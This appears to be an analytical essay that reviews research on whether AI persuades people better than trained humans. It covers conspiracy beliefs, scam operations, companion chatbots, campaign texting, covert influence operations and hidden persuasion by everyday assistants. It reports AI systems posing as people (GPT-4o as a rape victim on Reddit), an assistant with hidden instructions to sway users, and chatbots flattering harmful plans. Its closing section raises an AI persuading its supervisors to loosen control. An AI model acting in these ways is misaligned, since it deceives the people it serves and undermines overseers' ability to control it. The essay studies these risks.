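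Other results in the study are more reassuring. When the AI was told to use only accurate information, it raised belief in conspiracies less, by 4.6 points, and was not significantly better or worse at arguing against them. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one.

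The final experiment included a measure closer to action, in which people wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by between 16 and 23 points when arguing for the theory. (GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracies, and belief fell.) But the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory rose by less than 9 points with Claude and Grok and hardly at all with Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant. When AI argued against the theory, the share willing to post against it rose by 22 points.

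Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful in public because sharing something false could damage their reputation. If so, that risk limited the influence of persuaders that had been very successful at changing private belief. This fits Mercier's observation that people who accept a wild story often do little about it. It also casts doubt on treating large changes of opinion as evidence that an AI could get people to act on those opinions. The evidence is limited, though, because nobody actually posted anything. The experiments also included no human persuaders, so they can't show whether reputational risk limits AI persuaders more or less than human ones.

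### Fraud

The stakes are much higher in fraud. In a romance-baiting scam, criminals build a friendship or romance with someone by text over weeks or months, then steer them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. Victims frequently lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked inside these operations, many of them victims of human trafficking, and reports that scam organisations already use language models widely.

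They also compared an AI with human operators in a controlled experiment. For a week, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners, one human and one AI, and believed both were human. Participants trusted the AI significantly more and complied with its requests 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human operators.

A gap that large is worrying, but with only 22 participants, a few people could have produced much of it. The experiment also covered only the stages of a scam in which the criminal builds trust, not the stage at which victims hand over large sums. In one scam company's division of about 300 people, Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the staff did the early work, following scripts and playbooks. More senior staff took over when it was time to get the money. An AI that outperformed the junior workers would make fraud cheaper and could increase the number of victims,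 but it would not necessarily match the senior staff at getting the money.

The scams also show that trained criminals can already persuade people to hand over everything they own, which no ten-minute laboratory conversation comes close to doing. They succeed partly by spending weeks on each victim and dropping anyone who seems unlikely to pay. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction could therefore be right without being very comforting, because it compares AI with humans who can already ruin some people. However, the victims believe they are making a profitable investment with the help of someone who cares about them, so they are not knowingly sacrificing their savings.

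### Long relationships with chatbots

Some people now talk to companion chatbots every day, which gives a chatbot far more time to influence them than any experiment on persuasion has allowed. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), which summarises research on these users, describes a group of "satisfied dependents" who report less loneliness but more problematic use. Some users of the companion chatbot Replika have described intense feelings of loss when the company changed the chatbot's behaviour. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes earlier findings that people who are emotionally dependent on Replika often see it as having needs that they must meet. Someone who neglects their friends to look after a chatbot's supposed feelings is arguably acting against their own interests.

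Surveys and interviews can't show that the chatbot caused the harm, because lonely people may be more likely to seek one out. Researchers have begun to address this with random assignment. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects* measured loneliness, time spent with other people and emotional dependence in a randomised study of extended use. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent three weeks either chatting with Replika or doing an activity without AI. These studies can help show whether using a chatbot is good or bad for people, but they weren't designed to test whether a chatbot with a goal of its own could talk someone into a decision against their own interests, or whether a human companion would be better at it.

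Harm from a long relationship with a chatbot may not involve persuasion. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he plans to leave his job and live off day trading, and the chatbot calls this a brave decision. If he then loses his savings, the chatbot has contributed to the loss, but the plan was his, and the chatbot may only have told him what he wanted to hear. Persuasion would have meant getting him to trade when he didn't want to. Agreement can do a lot of damage and takes no unusual skill, since even a simple program could call every plan brave.

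An experiment can separate changing people's minds from echoing what they already think by choosing the persuader's goal at random. In the paid quiz, software assigned each persuader an answer to defend, so Claude's success can't have come just from repeating what quiz takers already thought. Nobody assigns goals this way to companion chatbots in ordinary use, so a record of someone gradually adopting a harmful belief over months of conversation doesn't show how much the chatbot influenced the person and how much it echoed them.

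In practice, persuasion and agreement can be hard to tell apart. In the conspiracy experiments, people rated the AI as more collaborative when it argued for the theory than when it argued against it. Costello and colleagues suggest that people may have chosen theories they already found partly believable, so the AI was encouraging an existing inclination. Jones and colleagues also found that AI advisers that flattered people were more likely to win them over, although this is only a correlation. A chatbot built to please its users might therefore become more persuasive as a side effect. But if people made bad decisions because a chatbot agreed with them, that would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is about changing what people do.

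### From small losses to large ones

An AI's lead over a human persuader, measured with small stakes, could be very different with large ones. Suppose people's willingness to do something follows a bell curve, and everyone above a certain point agrees. A trained human raises everyone's willingness by 0.2 standard deviations, and an AI raises it by 0.5. If 40% of people would agree to a small request without persuasion, the human gets 48% to agree and the AI gets 60%, a lead of 12 points.

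Now suppose the request is so harmful to the person that only one in a thousand would agree unprompted. The same shifts raise this to about 0.19% with the human persuader and 0.48% with the AI. The AI's lead shrinks to 0.3 points, although it wins over about four times as many extra people. Whether this counts as "meaningfully" outperforming humans depends on what the persuader wants. Someone trying to corrupt one particular official would hardly notice the difference, but a fraudster who contacted a million people would gain about 3,800 extra victims with the AI and 900 with the human.

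This calculation assumes that a persuader shifts people just as far when more is at stake. The small effects on clicking and on public posts suggest that this assumption may overstate AI's influence. If people become more careful as the stakes rise, human persuaders should have smaller effects too, and nobody knows whether their effects or AI's would shrink faster. AI could lose its lead if people insist on dealing with a human they trust before taking a serious risk, or extend it if high-stakes decisions take weeks of patient conversation that no human adviser has time for.

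Researchers can't ethically settle this question by raising the stakes in their experiments, so defenders of the prediction can't point to an experiment in which a capable AI tried to persuade people to make a large sacrifice and failed.

There is evidence against the prediction, but it concerns small losses. AI misled people into losing a chance at £10 more often than motivated amateurs did, and it persuaded people to donate more of a £1 bonus than professional fundraisers did. None of these experiments compared AI with trained humans at persuading people to give up something they knew they would badly miss, so the prediction is untested for the sacrifices that would matter most.

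## Whether experimental results carry over to elections and daily life

In nearly all experiments that compare AI with human persuaders, the researchers arranged the conversations and paid people to read long replies and write back. A political campaign or a fraudster has to get people's attention first. People who think reach matters more than skill expect most attempts to fail at this step, however good the persuader is.

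Tadepalli, who argues this view most forcefully, accepts that the best models out-persuade the best humans researchers can find, but calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion". Participants volunteer their attention and treat the chatbot as trustworthy by default. They probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly either, or they would not have agreed to take part. A canvasser, by contrast, has to stop the voter from shutting the door. Simon agrees that being persuasive is the "easy" part and getting someone's attention is difficult. Linch also doubts that AI has much influence outside the laboratory, but allows for some notable exceptions.

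If they are right, few people start a conversation with a persuasive AI, many of those soon leave it, and most of the rest gradually return to their old opinions.

### Getting voters to reply

Some American campaigns used AI chatbots to text voters before the November 2026 midterms. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes these chatbots as language models loaded with campaign-approved material, each able to hold thousands of conversations a day. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who used them, called himself "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that someone was listening. Citing the CBS report, Tadepalli says that only 1.7% of the voters targeted in one campaign replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who did stayed engaged for an hour or more.

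Other campaigns had similar results. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, offering a virtual assistant to answer questions. Just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a partner at the texting firm Vector Political said that 5% to 10% of people respond. But the firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. Both figures could be right if the firm texted each person several times.

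As an illustration, suppose that a campaign contacts 1,000,000 people and 1.7% of them reply. The conversation moves those 17,000 people by 10 percentage points on average and has no effect on anyone else. The average shift across everyone contacted is

0.017 × 10 = 0.17 percentage points.

That may overstate the chatbot's effect. If it fully persuaded only the people who stayed for a long conversation, about 15% of those who replied, and had no effect on the rest, the average effect would be less than 0.03 points.

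Persuasive skill adds little to a campaign when so few people reply. AI beat professional canvassers by about six points in text conversations, so replacing them with AI would gain a campaign about 0.1 points across everyone it contacted. Doubling the reply rate would gain 0.17 points. An advertisement doesn't need a reply. One that moved its viewers by 0.7 points, the average effect on vote intention in the 2016 advertising experiments, would match the chatbot if only a quarter of the audience saw it.

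However, these reply rates are weak evidence about whether AI can win attention on its own. A Republican strategist told NPR that a human almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over only when someone answers. Political texts are also unpopular. A woman in Cleveland told NPR that she gets up to five a day and finds them "super, super" annoying. A fair comparison would randomly split a list in half, send everyone the same opening text, and have people answer replies from one half and an AI answer replies from the other. It would also test an opening text written by AI.

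The voters who reply to a campaign text may also differ from paid study participants. They could be curious and undecided, or committed opponents who want to argue, so the effect on them could be well above or below the 10 points in the illustration.

North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose in the first message that a voter is talking to a virtual assistant. This may put some people off replying, but it may not make the AI less persuasive to those who do reply. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. In the experiments Tomaino describes, people who thought they were talking to an AI were more persuaded, because they argued back less.

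### What remains after several months

Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone from their experiments to a follow-up survey in September 2026. 2,782 people from the attitude studies rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. The table compares the effects on these people at the two times.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation (pp) | Effect 5 to 10 months later (pp) | 95% interval for the later effect |
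|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

AI's lead over humans fell from 5.6 points to 1.5 (interval 0.5 to 2.4). A lead that small would matter only to someone with a very large audience. In the donation study's follow-up, people who had talked to the AI gave 1.4 points more of their new £1 bonus than those who had talked to a canvasser (interval −2.2 to 5.0), so the difference could easily be due to chance.

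The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, and many participants did not return. But people who had talked to AI were about as likely to return as those who had talked to humans, and AI's advantage in the attitude studies remained in statistical checks for uneven dropout.

A bigger difficulty in applying these results to elections is that nobody measured opinions in between. Most of the effect may have vanished within a week, or it may have lasted until the spring. A campaign needs it to last only until polling day. Linch notes that when GPT-4 talked people out of conspiracy theories, the effect was still there two months later. So a chatbot conversation in October could still influence voters in November, but most of the effect of one in January would probably be gone by then.

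A persuader could also talk to the same people again. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as an open question, because the effects could add up, or a second conversation could merely restore whatever part of the first one's effect had faded.

### Looking for AI's influence in election results

Tadepalli argues that if AI were changing many votes, the 2026 midterms should have shown it. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost badly. Tadepalli reasons that effective AI messaging would have produced a late swing towards the Republicans that polls partly missed, but polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli adds that the campaigns acknowledged the advertisements weren't very effective.

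AI has beaten experts at persuading people in conversation, which is what the experiments with debaters and canvassers tested. AI-generated advertisements are weak evidence about that ability because their viewers can't answer back. An advertisement with AI footage may also fail for the same reasons that other advertisements do.

We can't tell from the election result what would have happened without the advertisements. Republicans might have lost by slightly more, and a party may spend most heavily in the races where it is already in trouble. Polling error isn't a good measure of persuasion either, because if an advertisement changes someone's mind in September, an October poll will count the new opinion. Only very late persuasion would make the polls wrong. An error of four points is more than 20 times the shift in the texting illustration, so a campaign could have achieved that shift,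 or several times as much, without anyone being able to detect it in the results.

Even a randomised experiment would struggle to detect it. Suppose a campaign texted one random group of voters and left another alone, then somehow learned how every individual voted. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.17 points in a close race, each group would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.0017² ≈ 1.4 million people,

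where 0.25 is the variance of a vote that is equally likely to go either way.

A better design would randomise people after they reply. Of the 17,000 who replied in the illustration, half would talk to a persuasive chatbot and half to a neutral one that explained how to vote. If the campaign could survey all of them afterwards, it could estimate the effect on repliers to within about 1.5 points, easily enough to detect a 10-point effect. This would show whether a chatbot can persuade people who weren't paid to talk to it. Multiplying the effect on repliers by the reply rate would give the average effect on everyone contacted.

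It is also early to expect visible results. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin chatbot, worked with ten campaigns in 2025. It was aiming for more than 100 in 2026 and had reached about half that number by July. Texting companies told NPR that their clients prefer not to go public, partly to protect their methods and partly because they don't know how voters will react. Some campaigns use chatbots mainly to find out what voters care about, so those chatbots could succeed without persuading anyone.

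The midterms are better evidence against the idea that AI has already made campaigning irresistible, because the party that spent nine times as much on AI advertisements lost heavily.

### Influence operations without an audience

Foreign influence operations have fewer scruples than election campaigns and don't need to disclose anything. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. According to Tadepalli, none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation has spread. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

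These operators could produce as much fluent text as they wanted, but nobody read it. That supports the view that getting attention was their main problem. But the first report describes how people used the models of 2024, and the scale measures spread, not how many readers changed their minds. A company also can't report operations it hasn't noticed, so an operation whose accounts passed as ordinary citizens and drew real replies might never appear in any report.

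This excuse has limits, because anyone can explain a lack of evidence by saying that the successes are hidden. But at least one covert success is known. In a test by University of Zurich researchers on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, GPT-4o out-persuaded nearly all real users while posing as people such as a rape victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The forum's users had not agreed to take part in an experiment or to discuss rape with a machine pretending to be a victim. The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash. The need for consent also makes this kind of evidence rare, because researchers who ask for it end up with people who are willing to be studied.

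The Reddit result is evidence that AI can persuade people who aren't paid to listen. These users were unpaid, discussed opinions they had chosen to post, and could ignore any reply. But they had invited strangers to argue with them, which few people do when a canvasser comes to the door. The test therefore shows more about how AI can persuade willing listeners than about how it could find them.

More recent efforts may come closer to the conditions in which AI does well. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations instead of only posting messages. Other operations still rely on posts. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell its chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind, which is plausible, but nobody has measured their effect.

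### Real candidates and cheap conversations

People who doubt that AI will reach many voters can still accept that it can influence those who talk to it. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this influence during national election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland by randomly assigning people to talk to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates. According to Simon's article on AI persuasion, the conversations changed candidate preferences more than traditional video advertisements do, and relevant facts and evidence seemed to account for most of the effect. Tadepalli puts the effects at several times those of typical political advertisements.

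This makes it harder to dismiss the experiments as being about policies nobody cares about. People in the middle of an election campaign have heard a lot about the candidates, and many have a party loyalty to defend. But Lin and colleagues arranged the conversations, so their study can't show how many voters would have had one otherwise.

AI conversations cost so little that a campaign can use them even if most people ignore them, but it still has to pay to reach people. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, uses simulations based on real-world figures to estimate that, including the cost of exposure, persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with AI and $100 with traditional campaign methods. A campaign with $10 million to spend could therefore persuade about 135,000 to 208,000 voters with AI instead of 100,000.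 That is a useful saving, but it doesn't let whoever has the best chatbot decide elections. The paper reaches a similar conclusion about current systems, and warns that this may change as models improve and it becomes easier to get large numbers of people to talk to them.

The reply rate also limits how much a campaign gains from using AI instead of volunteers. In the illustration, 17,000 people reply. If each conversation takes 14 minutes, as in the experiments, they take about 4,000 hours in total, which 100 volunteers could cover in a 40-hour week. The gain is larger at a national scale, because American campaigns send billions of texts in each election cycle. If 1.7% of one billion texts led to a conversation, the same 100 volunteers would need almost 20 years of full-time work, while a company could run enough copies of an AI to answer everyone within seconds.

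### Persuasion by an everyday assistant

Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, so a company that runs one can reach its users without sending them unwanted texts. It could change what the chatbot tells them by changing its instructions. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed, but they might not notice a subtler change.

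Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler form of persuasion. They built an assistant with web search, voice and other features of commercial chatbots, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks to get used to it, 3,160 people entered the main experiment. Some participants' assistants had hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used the assistant without those instructions, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

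Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by an estimated 1 percentage point in the intended direction (interval −1.6 to 3.7). A single open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). On a broader index of attitudes, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for the hidden persuasion and 0.36 for the open conversation.

The assistant had few opportunities to persuade. Velez and colleagues paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, or 80 in total, but basic income came up in only two or three on average. After five weeks, two-thirds of the people in the hidden-persuasion group had not encountered it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested questions about money to everyone's home page, but 40% still never encountered the subject. The researchers had chosen basic income partly because they thought it would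 be easy to bring up, and their data suggest that people mention abortion, immigration and the war in Iran less often than jobs and the economy.

Velez and colleagues conclude that chatbots are very persuasive once a persuasive conversation takes place, but that such conversations seldom arise naturally. But lack of exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap. If hidden persuasion had no effect on the 40% of people who never encountered the topic, its average effect on the others was 0.034 / 0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations, which is still only about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The assistant could bring up basic income at most once per session, usually in passing, while the open conversation was entirely about it. The researchers also measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, before it had time to fade.

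A separate test in the same study suggests that the length and focus of a discussion matter more than whether the assistant announces its aim. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave either a favourable view or a balanced one. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. People can evidently pick up a slant from an assistant they are using for a task, if the task is about the subject of the slant.

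This experiment is the best available test of the fear that a trusted assistant will gradually change what its users think, and the result is mostly reassuring. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the influence was building up. However, the experiment lasted only eight weeks, while people might use an assistant for years, and it covered one policy. The average effect of 1 point is also larger than in the texting illustration, because the assistant reached 60% of its users instead of 1.7%. If the true effect is as large as the estimate, it would amount to 100,000 people among 10 million users, but the data are also compatible with no effect on this question.

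Assistants may also influence people without being instructed to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated thousands of everyday conversations with five language models, starting from Reddit questions on subjects such as mental health, marketing and politics. An AI classifier found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of popular human comments on the same questions. But the classification counts logical arguments and encouragement as techniques, so almost any helpful answer would qualify. Because the users were simulated, the study could not measure whether the replies changed anyone's mind. Much of this influence would also be unintentional, and so not strictly persuasion.

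### Who decides what the models will argue

The companies that build AI systems could have political influence even if their own chatbots never raised politics. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer can decide which positions its models will argue for. For example, both sides in a referendum might use the same model to talk to voters. If the model makes a strong case for one side and a case full of concessions for the other, the developer has favoured the first side, even though both had the same access at the same price.

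This could happen without anyone intending it. In the hidden-persuasion experiment, the assistant often argued for basic income without mentioning drawbacks, but often acknowledged the supposed benefits before arguing against it. It also found fewer natural openings for arguments against, and its hidden persuasion had a smaller effect in that direction (0.022 standard deviations, compared with 0.057). In the open conversations, the effect was larger against basic income (0.42) than in favour (0.22). A model's lean may therefore depend on the setting as well as the subject, which would make it hard for either side, or a regulator, to check that the model treated both sides equally.

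A company that wanted its own assistant to have a large effect would have to persuade more openly. Velez and colleagues argue that open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to drive customers away. Whether customers leave depends largely on whether they have an alternative and whether they mind the chatbot arguing for a position. Those who already agree with it may not object.

### Limited reach and the near-ceiling claim

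If AI persuaders change few votes in the next few elections, that won't show that Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the limits of persuasion, because weak influence would be just as likely if trained humans were far below the limit of skill. Human canvassers also find that many people don't answer the door or reply to texts. When 1.7% of people reply, a persuader who moves them by 7 points shifts the whole audience by 0.12 points, and one who is twice as good shifts it by 0.24 points. Both would look like failures in an election result, and nobody could tell from it which persuader was better.

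The hidden-persuasion experiment separates the two explanations better than an election can. The open conversation and the hidden assistant addressed the same policy, basic income, with people from the same pool of voters. The open conversation had a large effect, which would be unlikely if opinions about the policy were nearly impossible to move. The hidden assistant had less effect because it could make its case only rarely and briefly.

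Getting someone's attention, however, can itself be a persuasive skill. Linch's broad definition of persuasion includes it, and most advertisers would too. On that definition, a persuader who can't get a reply isn't very good, so AI's small influence so far would be evidence against its being far better than humans overall. It would not show that humans are close to the best possible at winning attention. The strategist's account of campaign texting suggests that AI has hardly been tried for that purpose.

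Limited reach also doesn't protect people whose job is to read what an AI writes. Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance about advanced AI depends partly on the AI being unable to talk its supervisors out of controlling it. A supervisor can't ignore the AI's messages the way a voter can ignore a campaign text, and may talk with it every day. Whether it could persuade the supervisor to do something dangerous depends on its skill and the supervisor's caution, neither of which can be estimated from response rates to political campaigns.
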